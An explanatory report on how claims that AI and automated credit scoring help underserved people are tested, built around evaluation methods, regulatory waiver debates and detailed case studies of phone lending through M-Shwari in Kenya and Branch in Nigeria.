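# How claims that AI benefits the underserved are tested and disputed

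## What a claim of benefit says and how it can be tested

AI systems now help to decide who gets a loan, check clinicians' notes and tutor schoolchildren. Companies, governments and aid organisations often say that their systems help the underserved, meaning people whom existing lenders, clinics or schools serve badly or not at all. A benefit claim states that a system makes a named group better off or gives it something it lacked. For example, the US lender Upstart calculated that its machine-learning model approves 27% more applicants than a traditional model would. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, published that figure in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* reports that six weeks of after-school tutoring with an AI chatbot gave pupils in Nigeria nearly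 two years' worth of typical learning.

Both claims depend on several steps. The system has to work, meaning that its scores predict repayment or its explanations of grammar are right. The people it is meant to help have to use it, and they must not have had something as good without it. They also have to end up better off in money, health or knowledge, or at least feel better about their lives. A rise in approvals is evidence about the first of these steps, while a test score is evidence about something much closer to the last. Even with a test score, a reader still needs to know what the other pupils did during those six weeks and whether the gain lasted.

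The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), for which the think tank convened 30 experts, similarly sorts evaluations into four levels. These cover whether the system performs as intended, whether people keep using the product, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether it improves outcomes such as verified learning, illness or income. The playbook includes what people would have had anyway in the last level, as the choice of comparison. This section treats it as a separate step because a claim about the underserved is above all a claim about what people lacked.

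Even the number of people who lack something can be uncertain. Alongside Upstart's results, the CFPB put the number of "credit invisible" Americans, those with no record at a national credit bureau, at 26 million. The CFPB later corrected its method, which roughly halved the original estimate and raised the number of people who have a record but no score by almost as much. American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* gives the corrected figure for 2010 as 13.5 million instead of 25.9 million, and the figure for 2020 as 7 million, or 2.7% of adults. The reclassified people are still not well served, but their problem is a credit file with too little in it, or nothing recent, rather than no file.

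### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants. Its old scoring approves 400 of them. A new model approves the same 400 and another 300, so the lender can truthfully announce a 75% rise in approvals. But 200 of those 300 would have borrowed elsewhere that month, from a rival app, a credit union, a moneylender or a relative. Access, the ability to get and use a service, has grown only for the other 100. The lender still hasn't measured whether those 100 are better off. One may use the loan to restock a shop, while another may default and find it harder to borrow next time.

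The 200 still matter, because they may have replaced an expensive loan with a cheaper one, or the reverse. The usual measure of price is the annual percentage rate, which is the cost of a loan, including fees, scaled to one year. A $15 fee on a $100 loan for 30 days is a rate of about 183%. If the 200 would otherwise have paid 300%, the new model has probably helped them. But the benefit is a lower price, so "credit for the excluded" would be the wrong description.

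The example is simplified because the new model approves everyone the old one approved. In practice, a new model usually refuses some of those people, and a net rise in approvals can hide those refusals.

### Finding the counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the system. Nobody can observe it directly, because a loan applicant, for example, either got the loan or did not. The Center for Global Development warns against assuming that the alternative is nothing, since it may be a simpler chatbot, a human teacher or a paper process.

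A case from outside AI shows how much the assumption can matter. In California, homeowners use a form of credit called PACE financing to pay for solar panels and other energy improvements. A commenter on a proposed CFPB rule for these loans estimated their environmental benefit as if none of the projects would have happened without them. The CFPB answered in the Federal Register (2025) that PACE lending had fallen in 2018, after California introduced ability-to-pay requirements, and new solar installations had shown no noticeable drop. Many homeowners had evidently found the money elsewhere. (PACE loans paid for only about 6% of such solar projects even at their peak, so a small drop would have been hard to see.)

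The cleanest way to see a counterfactual is a randomized trial, in which researchers assign people, clinicians or schools by chance to get the system or not. As the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* explains, chance makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so researchers can confidently attribute a difference in results to the system. The invented lender could toss a coin for each of the 300 extra applicants and approve only the heads. Researchers could then count how many of the refused applicants borrowed elsewhere. In *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) did something close to this with a loan app in Nigeria and found that its loans partly replaced borrowing from friends and family. Where refusing people seems wrong or impractical, the UK government suggests randomizing when they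 get access. Another option is to open the system to everyone and randomize who gets encouragement or training to use it.

Many systems are already in use before anyone considers a trial. If a system applies a cut-off, researchers can still use a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below it. Suppose the invented lender approves everyone who scores 600 or more. Applicants at 598 and 602 are nearly alike, but only those at 602 get the loan, so a sudden jump in savings at 600 is probably an effect of borrowing. The method fails if applicants can manipulate their scores to reach the cut-off. It also gives no direct information about people far from the cut-off, such as an applicant at 450, who may be the kind of person the benefit claim concerns. Björkegren and colleagues cite studies of phone loans in Kenya and Malawi that use this design.

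Simply comparing users with non-users is a much weaker test. Pupils who turn up for extra tutoring are often keener than those who stay away, and people tend to apply for emergency loans when things are already going badly.

A good comparison can still use the wrong measure. A process measure records how well someone did a task, such as writing a full clinical note. An outcome measure records what happened to people as a result, such as recovery. Process measures are cheaper and faster to collect, but they sometimes suggest a benefit when outcomes get worse. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* describes a study in China in which students' homework improved but their exam results fell sharply when they began using generative AI on their own.

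### How sure a study can be

Studies measure effects in different units, such as naira, test points or answers on a depression questionnaire. To compare them, researchers divide the gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the results are. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations would move a pupil from 50th place in a class of 100 to about 38th, if the scores follow a bell curve. Converting that into "years of learning" requires a further assumption about how much pupils normally learn in a year. The same 0.3 equals two years of learning where pupils gain 0.15 a year, but one year where they gain 0.3, so an effect sounds more impressive where pupils normally learn less.

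Suppose that, of the 300 extra applicants, the 100 with nowhere else to borrow would gain 0.3 standard deviations on an index of financial health if they got a loan, and the other 200 would gain nothing. The average gain would be 0.1. The lender approves 150 at random and refuses the other 150, and researchers compare the two groups. With so few people, chance alone can shift the measured difference considerably. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. (Strictly, the method for calculating a 95% interval produces a range containing the true effect in 95 studies out of 100.) Here the interval extends 1.96 × √(1/150 + 1/150), or about 0.23, on either side of the estimate. If the trial measured exactly 0.1, the interval would run from −0.13 to 0.33, which includes modest harm, no effect and a large gain.

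Statistical power is the chance that a study of a given size detects a real effect. By the usual test, a study detects an effect when its 95% interval excludes zero. The lender's trial has a power of about 14% by that test, so it would miss a real benefit roughly six times in seven. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which takes about 16/d² people in each group, where d is the effect in standard deviations. That is about 180 people per group for an effect of 0.3, and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. The 200 applicants who had other options shrink the average effect to a third, which makes the necessary trial nine times as large. J-PAL's *Six rules of thumb for understanding statistical power*, guidance from a research network that runs randomized trials, explains that a programme which few people take up also needs a bigger sample. Trials that assign whole schools or clinics need bigger samples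 too, because pupils in one school tend to resemble each other and each extra pupil adds less information.

Effects on rare outcomes are even harder to detect. To detect a fall in treatment failures from 4 in 100 patients to 3 in 100, a trial needs about 5,300 patients in each group, even when it assigns them one by one. A co-author of the trial of an AI assistant that checks clinicians' notes in Nairobi estimated that about 139,000 people would be needed, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Trials of that size are expensive, which is one reason so much of the evidence on health tools consists of process measures.

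J-PAL's *Essentials of Sample Size and Power* (2023) warns against confusing "absence of evidence" with "evidence of absence". A null result from the lender's 300-person trial could only be absence of evidence. With 3,000 people in each group, the interval would narrow to about 0.05 on either side of the estimate, and an estimate of zero would then be good evidence that the average effect is small. Even then, some people could have gained while others lost. Claims about the underserved often concern a minority of a product's users, so a trial has to be large enough to estimate the effect on that minority separately.

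The developer of an AI product may change the model during a trial, a problem that most older programmes do not have. The Center for Global Development advises evaluators to freeze the version, or to test a limited number of versions and label each one, because otherwise nobody can tell which version produced the result.

### Phone data and simpler models

Much of the lending evidence concerns digital credit, meaning small, short-term, high-cost loans that people apply for and receive by phone. An automated score determines approval. The score may draw on how the applicant uses the phone, and the methods behind it are sometimes simpler than what people now call AI. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (2017) compares a random forest that uses phone indicators with a stepwise logistic model that uses credit-bureau records. A random forest averages the predictions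 of many decision trees. A logistic model adds up weighted facts about the applicant and converts the total into a probability.

The evidence still bears on the question because most of the steps in the chain come after the model scores the borrower. Someone who borrows $15 at a high rate faces the same due date and fee whichever model approved the loan. The claim is also the same, that automated scoring reaches people without a credit history. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit*, a summary of research on such loans, treats the findings as especially informative for newer consumer products such as buy-now-pay-later. It is more cautious about loans meant for productive uses, many of which nobody has evaluated. The choice of borrowers does not automatically carry over, since a more accurate model may approve different people, at different prices, and those people may fare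 better or worse.

### The argument for lighter oversight

Benefit claims often support a request that a regulator relax a rule. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, under which AI companies could identify "obstructive regulations" and ask for a waiver, as Cruz put it in a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee. Written out in full, the argument for such relief has four premises:

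1. The benefit is real: the named group does end up better off.
2. The rule blocks it: the product could not reach these people and comply.
3. The harm from lifting the rule is smaller than the benefit, or someone can undo it.
4. No condition short of a waiver, such as human review or a warning to users, would let the benefit through.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Suppose a law requires the invented lender to give every refused applicant a reason, and its new model cannot supply one. A trial showing that the 100 newly served borrowers are better off would support premise 1 but would not test the others. The rule blocks the benefit only if no explainable model would have found the same 100 people. As for harm, the lender can cancel a $50 debt, but a default may stay on the borrower's credit record for years, and even a reversible harm is reversed only if somebody notices it. On the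 last premise, the lender might be able to pay staff to review refusals and write the reasons, though the company could fairly reply that at some cost the loans to those 100 people stop being worth making.

Supporters of waivers also respond to the demand for proof by arguing that nobody can measure a benefit while the law keeps the product off the market. On this view, a waiver is partly an experiment, and premise 1 can be weakened to "the benefit is likely enough to be worth testing".

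Regulators can give relief in several forms. In a no-action letter, a regulator states that it does not intend to act against a named product under stated rules. A regulatory sandbox suspends chosen rules for a company for a limited time, subject to conditions and reporting duties. An exemption takes a product or a class of firms out of a rule altogether, often with no end date.

How much of the argument an applicant must prove varies widely. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, a company must show potential substantial benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the identified risks. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, and the state audits the company throughout. The law requires safeguards and reporting but no comparison group, so whether a waiver produces evidence about welfare depends on what the state and the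 company agree to measure.

The CFPB's January 2025 policy on no-action letters was much stricter. An applicant had to explain what consumers would gain if the product were sold without complying with the law at issue. A claim of increased access was "insufficient", according to the Federal Register; the applicant had to prove that the product met an untapped need. The CFPB withdrew the policy on 12 May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

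Cruz's bill would require applicants for waivers of federal regulations to show how the potential benefits outweigh the risks once safeguards are in place. Congress had not enacted the bill when the legislation database AGORA collected its copy in February 2026. Waivers would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*. The consumer group Public Citizen objects that a waiver would take effect automatically if the agency responsible for the rule did not act within 90 days.

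## M-Shwari, a phone loan from a Kenyan bank

M-Shwari is a savings account with a small loan attached that customers use entirely by phone. The Commercial Bank of Africa, now called NCBA, launched it in November 2012 with Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company. M-Shwari runs on M-PESA, Safaricom's mobile-money service, which two-thirds of Kenyan adults were using by 2015. It was the first large loan product in a developing country to score poor customers on their phone records. The bank used a strict cut-off score, which later let economists measure the loans' effects.

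### How the loan works

To qualify, a customer must have used M-PESA for at least six months. The bank's algorithm scores her as soon as she opens an account. It uses Safaricom's records of how much airtime she buys, how often she runs out, how many airtime advances she takes and how much money passes through her M-PESA account. At first the bank had not yet lent to phone borrowers, so it based the score on how Safaricom customers had repaid airtime advances, as Cook and McKay explain in *How M-Shwari Works* (2015). It replaced this score once it had seen how M-Shwari customers repaid their loans.

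The customer sees a loan limit, which may be zero, but never her score. The bank raises the limit if she saves in the account or repays on time. In 2015 the limits ranged from KSh 100 (about $1) to KSh 100,000, and the average loan was KSh 1,280.

Each loan lasts 30 days and carries a 7.5% fee. A customer who borrows KSh 1,000 owes KSh 1,075 a month later, an annual percentage rate of about 90%, roughly double what Kenyan microfinance lenders charged at the time. The fee stays the same if she repays early, so repaying after ten days raises the annual rate to about 270%. The government now also charges excise duty of 1.5% of the loan, according to NCBA's *M Shwari Key Facts* (2023), which brings the total charge to 9%.

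If a borrower hasn't repaid by day 31, the bank renews the loan for another 30 days and charges the fee again on whatever she still owes. Around day 60 it takes any savings in her M-Shwari account, and Safaricom stops giving her airtime advances. On day 120 the bank reports her to a credit bureau, where the late payment stays on her record for five years. The bank does not deduct from her airtime or M-PESA balance without her consent.

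### Who counted as underserved

M-Shwari's supporters took the underserved to be adults without a bank account or a formal loan. Cook and McKay wrote that the product had already given millions of poor, previously unbanked Kenyans "the full benefits of a banking product". FSD Kenya, a development organisation that had also helped the bank build its score, published their report jointly with CGAP, a financial-inclusion group based at the World Bank. M-Shwari had lent to 2.8 million people by the end of 2014, whereas in early 2013 about 700,000 Kenyans had a personal bank loan and 310,000 had a microfinance loan.

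The same report shows that these customers were better off than Kenyans overall. In 2014, 70% of them lived above the poverty line, against 49% of the population, and 54% had another bank account, against 27%. (CGAP's *Top 10 Things to Know About M-Shwari* gives 54% as the share *without* another account, but the report's chart and text both give it as the share with one.) So a little under half of the customers were new to banking. The share of customers above the poverty line had fallen from 81% a year earlier, so the mix was shifting towards poorer people.

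In 2015 nobody yet had good evidence on whether the loans left these customers better off.

### A comparison at the cut-off

The bank lent to new customers only if they scored above zero. Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019), in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, used that cutoff for a regression discontinuity. They randomly sampled 6,000 customers who had opened accounts in early 2015 and scored from −9 to 10. Interviewers reached 4,136 of them by phone between September 2016 and January 2017. FSD Kenya paid for the research.

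For each outcome Y, such as having a loan, they estimated

Y = α + βD + γ₁X + γ₂XD + ε

where X is the customer's distance from the cut-off, D is 1 for customers above it and 0 for everyone else, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The equation draws one straight line through the results below the cut-off and another through those above it, and β is the gap between the two lines where they meet the cut-off.

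We can reasonably read β as an effect of the loans because customers could hardly have chosen their side of the cutoff. They knew neither their score nor the formula, and the bank assigned the score before anyone asked to borrow. The researchers found no suspicious bunching of customers just above zero. People on the two sides were alike in age, airtime use, M-PESA balances, household size and schooling, and were equally likely to answer the survey.

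But the study measures the effect of qualifying from the start, which is a smaller contrast than having a loan versus having none. Customers who started below zero could earn a limit by saving, and by the time of the survey 21% of them had an M-Shwari loan, compared with 34% of those who started above. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Share below the cut-off | Effect of qualifying (percentage points) | 95% interval |
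|---|---|---|---|
| Has an M-Shwari loan | 21.0% | +13.3 | 7.8 to 18.8 |
| Has a loan of any kind | 45.5% | +10.6 | 4.5 to 16.7 |
| Has an informal loan | 6.7% | +0.1 | −2.8 to 3.0 |
| Went without something after a shock | 67.9% | −6.3 | −12.2 to −0.4 |
| The same, using scores from −4 to 5 only | 69.8% | −5.2 | −13.8 to 3.4 |

The evidence on access is strong. People who qualified borrowed more, and the authors found no fall in loans from banks, microfinance lenders, cooperatives, savings groups or informal sources. They concluded that M-Shwari added to people's other borrowing rather than replacing it. The finding on informal loans is a little less certain because so few people reported one. The data cannot rule out a drop of 2.8 points, which would mean that M-Shwari had replaced about two in five of these loans. Cook and McKay, using interviews and household diaries, did see a slight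 shift away from borrowing from family, friends and moneylenders.

### Spending after a shock

Nearly 90% of the households had suffered a shock in the previous six months, such as an illness, a death, a lost job or a failed crop. Among those below the cut-off, 68% had gone without meals, medicine or other purchases as a result. Qualifying for M-Shwari cut that share by 6.3 percentage points. This is the study's main finding about welfare. It is plausible because fast money is most useful in an emergency, and borrowers often said they had spent the loan on one.

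The result is also fragile. The confidence interval almost touches zero, and it includes zero when the analysis uses only the scores closest to the cut-off, although the estimate hardly changes. Meals, medicine and other purchases each show a fall, but none is statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. The simple averages also barely differ. On a closely related question, 63.3% of households above the cut-off and 62.8% of those below it had cut their spending. A gap can still exist at the cut-off if people with higher scores tend to cut more anyway, but then the result depends heavily on how well two straight lines fit the data.

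The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If it came entirely through the 13 people in every 100 who had an M-Shwari loan only because they qualified early, then almost half of them avoided a cut thanks to loans that averaged KSh 480, or about $5. The bank's own records show a larger difference in borrowing, 24 points, which lowers the share to about a quarter. Early approval also brought larger limits and more frequent loans to people who would have borrowed eventually, so part of the effect may have come through them. Even so, the estimate is large for loans of this size, and the true effect is probably nearer the small end of the interval.

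The authors found no effect on savings, assets or total consumption, and said that such small loans could not be expected to transform anyone's finances. The estimate for assets is too imprecise to be conclusive, with an interval from about 15% lower to 23% higher.

People who qualified did not spend a detectably larger share of their budget on interest. About 7% of borrowers defaulted on their first loan, both above and below the qualifying line. But far more people borrowed above the line, so qualifying led to roughly two extra first-loan defaults per 100 people, compared with six households in 100 that no longer had to cut back. The paper does not report how many defaulters ended up with a bad credit record.

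### People far from the cut-off

The sample covers about 15% of the accounts opened in those months, from the middle of the range of scores, and Bharadwaj and colleagues write that their results apply to that band. In a separate sample of later accounts, customers across all scores borrowed an average of about KSh 8,200 in roughly a year, while those near the cut-off, like the people in the study, borrowed KSh 3,200.

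Little is known about people who scored well below the cutoff for a loan. The bank and FSD Kenya once tried lending to customers whose scores were too low to qualify, and found them about twice as risky. With extra data, they could identify a safer group among these customers, which added a million potential borrowers in December 2014. Kenyans without a phone or an M-PESA history, who include many of the poorest, never received a score.

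### The 2016 interest cap

In September 2016 Kenya capped the interest on bank loans at 14.5% a year. M-Shwari avoided the cap because the bank had registered its charge with the central bank as a "facilitation fee" rather than interest. Two rival banks had to cut the price of their phone loans from 6% to 9% a month to about 1%.

*Interest Rate Caps, Competition, and Strategic Borrowing* (Narayanan, Suri and Bharadwaj, 2026) followed M-Shwari customers for 46 days on either side of the change. The chance that a customer had a loan on a given day rose by a tenth, from 1.8% to about 2%. The rise came from riskier customers, while the safest ones borrowed less, probably because they could now get cheaper loans elsewhere. In the paper's model of the market, the exemption left the average borrower slightly worse off than before the cap. Capping M-Shwari as well would have been much worse for the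 average borrower, because lenders would have stopped serving people with low credit scores, although those with high scores would have gained.

This is a careful version of the argument that a protective rule can shut out the people it is meant to protect. The evidence that lenders turn away risky borrowers under a cap is fairly good. The welfare figures are weaker support, because the model assumes that every loan is worth more to the borrower than it costs. Losing access to a loan therefore always counts as a loss in the model, so it cannot be used to judge whether the riskiest customers were better off for borrowing at 90%.

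The cap may also have affected the earlier study, whose interviews began in the month it took effect. Rival banks were becoming more selective about borrowers at the time, so people whom M-Shwari had refused may have had fewer other places to borrow than usual.

In another follow-up, *Improving Financial Inclusion through Digital Savings and Credit*, Bharadwaj and Suri (2020) studied a 2016 promotion that rewarded customers for saving and for repaying on time. They found that it permanently increased borrowing, but that the extra saving faded when the rewards stopped.

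### From one loan to digital credit in general

The M-Shwari result was soon treated as evidence about digital credit in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues use "digital loans" and "loans from M-Shwari" interchangeably, which is harmless within their sample, where 93% of digital loans came from M-Shwari. Their 2019 abstract ended by warning that such loans "are not a panacea". The abstract of the journal version, *Fintech and household resilience to shocks* (Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack, 2021), reports the same estimates but ends by calling fintech tools potentially "a crucial way to improve financial access". In *Welfare Impacts of Micro-Loans in Nigeria*, a 2020 trial plan, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues described the Kenyan study as the only rigorous causal evidence on digital loans and summarised it as finding that digital loans improve resilience. They cited it to explain why another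 trial was needed, but a reader who stopped at that summary would take it as a claim about the whole industry.

Part of the result probably carries over to other lenders, since any lender that sends money within seconds can help a household buy medicine that evening. But the net benefit also depends on the price, what happens to borrowers who pay late and how many other lenders they already owe, and M-Shwari was unusual in most of these respects. A supervised bank made the loans and bore the losses. It charged one fee, which CGAP's *Digital Credit* contrasts with the jumble of charges on much other consumer credit. Even so, only three of the 15 customers CGAP interviewed had a basic grasp of the price and the repayment period. Tala and Branch, two popular loan apps run by non-banks, collected their data from customers' phones, and Kenya later passed a separate law for lenders of that kind.

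The loan market also became more crowded. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that by 2020 credit bureaus held negative records on 3.2 million Kenyans, and that mobile loans accounted for most of the defaults. That figure covers many lenders and has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the loans made people poorer. But in such a market, one more loan may do less good than it did for someone whose only digital lender was M-Shwari.

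M-Shwari and the lending market around it have also changed. Safaricom now sees lending as the next gap to fill, according to Ndege (2026) in *Why M-PESA sees Kenya's next financial gap in credit*. The average digital loan in Kenya has reached KSh 16,341, according to Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341 as more Kenyans borrow for food*. That is 34 times the average loan in the study. According to an undated press report on the site Money in Africa, M-Shwari raised its minimum loan from KSh 500 to KSh 2,000 to reduce defaults, and moved customers who did not qualify for that much to a more expensive overdraft. If that minimum still applies, most of the study's participants could no longer get the loan it evaluated.

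## A randomized trial of app loans in Nigeria

The M-Shwari study could only compare customers close to the bank's cut-off. Approving some applicants at random avoids this limit, and a loan app in Nigeria was already doing that in 2019. Björkegren and colleagues used this practice to run the first randomized trial of whether digital loans leave borrowers better off. They do not name the lender, but Park, Blumenstock and Robinson identify it as Branch, one of the non-bank apps mentioned earlier, in their 2022 review, *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies*. Blumenstock also worked on the trial.

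### How the trial worked

Branch, which scores applicants on their phone data, requires a bank account but no credit history. Loans run from 1,000 naira ($2.60) to 200,000 naira ($528) and are usually due after 28 days. Borrowers in the trial paid 15% to 22% a month, an annual percentage rate of 195% to 287%, more than twice what M-Shwari charged. Branch charges no late fee, but customers who default cannot borrow from it again.

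Branch was already approving a random 4% of new customers regardless of their score, to check its scoring and learn whether people it would otherwise refuse would repay. For the trial, it drew another random 4%, who got a loan only if their score passed the usual threshold. The two groups totaled 46,937 people, who installed the app between August 2019 and February 2020. Branch also randomized the maximum first loan for each approved applicant, from 1,000 to 13,000 naira (about $3 to $36). The trial could therefore measure the effect of getting a loan at all and, separately, the effect of being offered a larger one.

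Most people in the final sample had passed the threshold, so Branch would have lent to them in either group. Automatic approval changed access only for low scorers, the people the inclusion claim is about. Even a lender that uses phone data instead of bank records would have turned them away. The trial cannot show what Branch's ordinary customers gain, because Branch did not randomly refuse any high-scoring applicants.

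The participants were not the poorest Nigerians. Three-quarters were men, a third lived in Lagos and nearly all used a bank account. Park and colleagues report that they averaged 14.2 years of schooling, compared with 6.7 nationally.

### The 3% who answered

About three months after people installed the app, they received a text message inviting them to a 25-minute phone interview. About 4,550 replied, and interviewers completed 2,057 calls. The researchers dropped 439 people who had never received a credit score, which left 1,618, or 3.4% of those enrolled.

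A low response rate makes it harder to generalize, but a difference in response between the two groups is worse because it can undo the randomization. The final sample included 2.8% of the people with automatic approval and 4.1% of the others. Much of the gap arose when the researchers dropped people without a score, which removed 31% of the automatically approved interviewees and only 13% of the rest. According to the paper, these people had typically never opened the app, or their data had failed to upload. Neither reason is obviously related to which group someone was in, so the gap is puzzling.

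The authors call the difference in attrition slight and reweight the answers to account for how many people responded in each group and when they had signed up. The weights cannot correct for unmeasured differences in who responded. The groups looked alike in age, sex, schooling and household size, which is reassuring. But under Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues' *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2020), the lender was to send the invitations, and a borrower in arrears may well ignore a text from the company she owes. If that happened often, the trial overstates the benefit of approval.

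### What approval changed

Low-scoring applicants with automatic approval borrowed 11,657 naira ($30) more from Branch over the three months than those who had to meet the score threshold. Automatic approval raised the share with a loan from any source by 37 percentage points (95% interval 27 to 47). This increase is far below the 85% of approved applicants who took a loan, probably because many of the people Branch refused borrowed elsewhere or succeeded when they applied again. Approval also reduced borrowing from friends and family and, slightly, from moneylenders.

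The table shows how these applicants fared. The intervals come from the standard errors in the preprint, and SD stands for standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of automatic approval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective well-being | +0.28 SD | 0.07 to 0.49 |
| Financial health (score from 0 to 1) | +0.02 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Coping with a recent shock | +0.01 SD | −0.14 to 0.17 |
| Ability to get through a future emergency | −0.07 SD | −0.26 to 0.12 |
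| Women's economic empowerment | −0.09 SD | −0.24 to 0.06 |
| Household spending in the past week | about 0% | −39% to +65% |
| Odds of being in a higher income bracket | −13% | −46% to +41% |

The index of subjective well-being gives equal weight to one question about life satisfaction and to the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question survey of depression symptoms. Nearly all of the gain came from the PHQ-9, especially from people reporting that they felt less depressed and had fewer appetite problems. Life satisfaction rose too, but not significantly.

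This result is statistically significant, but the estimate is probably too high. The standard errors suggest that only about one person in six in the sample, or 250 to 300 people, had a low score. With so few people, an estimate must exceed 0.21 to be significant. If the true gain were 0.1, a trial of this size would detect it about one time in six, and the estimate would then be at least double the true gain.

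The researchers also changed their planned analysis, which was to compare everyone with automatic approval to everyone who faced the threshold. With that comparison, the gain in well-being would have been roughly 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, because five in six people could have had a loan anyway. The researchers instead split the sample by score. This is a sensible correction, and they list it among their departures from the plan, but the headline result depends on it.

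### What it means to rule out an effect

The authors write that they can rule out large effects, good or bad, on income and spending, resilience and women's empowerment. They measured how people coped with a shock by combining seven questions, such as whether the household had skipped meals, gone without treatment or sold belongings. The interval for the effect on this measure runs from −0.14 to 0.17. An average gain or loss of 0.3 lies well outside that range, so the data are hard to reconcile with it. A gain or loss of 0.1 lies inside the range, so the trial cannot distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

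In Kenya, people who qualified for M-Shwari were 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without something after a shock. Björkegren and colleagues rebuilt this measure with their Nigerian data and estimated a gain of 0.7 points. But the interval runs from about −12 to +14 points, so the Nigerian trial neither confirms nor contradicts the Kenyan result. The Kenyan customers had also held their accounts for longer, at least 18 months compared with about three in Nigeria.

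The claim about spending is weaker than it sounds, because reported spending varies so much between households that an effect can be small in standard deviations and large in naira. The interval ranges from the loans cutting household spending by about a third to raising it by about half. These percentages are approximate because the analysis uses a scale that resembles a logarithm but allows for zeros. Income was recorded in five broad brackets, one of which runs from 10,000 to 49,999 naira a month, so a $30 loan could raise someone's income noticeably without moving them to another bracket.

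### Larger loans

For each extra 1,000 naira in the first offer, people borrowed about 1,240 naira more in total, and their well-being rose by 0.007 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The estimated gain between the smallest and largest first offers was about 0.08 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.18. The data are consistent with either no benefit or a modest benefit from a bigger loan.

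The paper interprets the contrast with automatic approval as a sign that having some credit matters more than how much. That is plausible, but the trial did not directly test whether the two effects differ, and the interval for approval starts at 0.07.

### What the gain in well-being may mean

A gain of 0.28 standard deviations would be remarkable. Björkegren and colleagues cite a review in which cash transfers averaging $956 improved mental health by about 0.1 standard deviations. The extra borrowing in Nigeria was $86 on the same price-adjusted scale, and borrowers had to repay it with interest.

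The researchers offer several explanations, which they describe as speculation. Borrowers get the money when they ask for it, whereas a cash transfer comes on the programme's schedule. About half the borrowers had taken a loan for everyday needs, and more than a third for medical bills or rent. People may also feel better because they don't have to ask relatives for money, or because they know they can borrow next time.

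The timing of the interviews is another possible explanation. Borrowers had not yet repaid 46% of the credit they had received, so many had enjoyed the money without yet feeling the full cost. Some never would, since 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once and Branch charged them nothing extra for it, which made their loans partly a gift. The comparison group also consisted of people whose applications Branch had just refused, some of them more than once, and being turned down may have lowered their mood.

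The survey answers also have problems. Only 9% of respondents told interviewers that they had defaulted, compared with 23% in Branch's records, although some may have thought of an overdue loan as late rather than unpaid. The paper emphasizes that 86% of borrowers thought the terms were fair and 94% did not regret borrowing. But in an appendix table, 68% thought they would be "better off" without the lender. That fits so badly with the other answers that respondents may have misunderstood the question, or the table's label may be reversed.

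Borrowers' politeness towards the lender is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Politeness would most easily affect answers to a general question about satisfaction, but the improvement appeared mainly in answers to specific questions about symptoms.

Subjective well-being still belongs among the outcomes. More than half of the sample had at least mild symptoms of depression, and relief from them is a benefit whether or not income rises. But well-being can improve quickly and then decline when the debt falls due. In an earlier South African trial cited in the paper, access to small loans reduced depressive symptoms among men but increased stress. The Nigerian index does not measure stress.

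### Two titles and two abstracts

The trial plan had the neutral title "Welfare Impacts of Micro-Loans in Nigeria". The title of the 2022 preprint, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, emphasized the positive result. The journal version, by Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), has a neutral title again, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit*, which better suits a trial in which most measured outcomes did not change.

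The 2022 version reported that random approval "irrespective of credit score" raised well-being, which could be taken to mean that all applicants benefited. The 2025 abstract more clearly limits the gain to "those who otherwise would have been denied". Summaries of the research often omit this limit. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, for example, credits digital loans with modest improvements in well-being for "the average consumer", whom the Nigerian trial did not study.

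The new abstract is less careful in two other places. It states that a larger loan "does not have any effect", where the 2022 version described the effect as "insignificant". The preprint's figures support only the earlier wording. The new abstract also omits "short-term" from the sentence about ruling out large effects, although it still states that well-being was measured at three months.

### A lender that agreed to be studied

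Researchers need a lender's cooperation to approve loans at random, and the lenders that cooperate are unlikely to be typical. Branch already ran experiments, let economists question its customers and charged no late fees. Park and colleagues note that the lenders in such studies are major providers and may be more trustworthy than other apps. The trial detected no harm, but this is evidence about loans on Branch's terms. It is little evidence about the 434 apps that *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) audited in five countries, including Nigeria. Some of those apps' operators harass borrowers and their contacts.

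A lender may also provide the data and later advertise the result. A Kenyan lender approved some low-scoring applicants at random, as Branch did. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) used the lender's records to compare 5,023 of these borrowers with similar applicants who stayed rejected. It reports that the borrowers' incomes rose by 21% relative to the others, and that they sent and received 27% more text messages, which it treats as a sign of a stronger social network.

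These gains are much larger than any in the Nigerian results, but the design is weaker. The main analysis covers only people who later applied for another loan, because the lender collected the information then. Borrowers who defaulted or stopped using the app would tend to be left out. Repeating part of the analysis with data that the app gathers in the background gave similar results, but only for people who kept the app installed. Extra text messages are also a questionable sign of well-being, because borrowers whom lenders are pursuing for repayment get more of them too.

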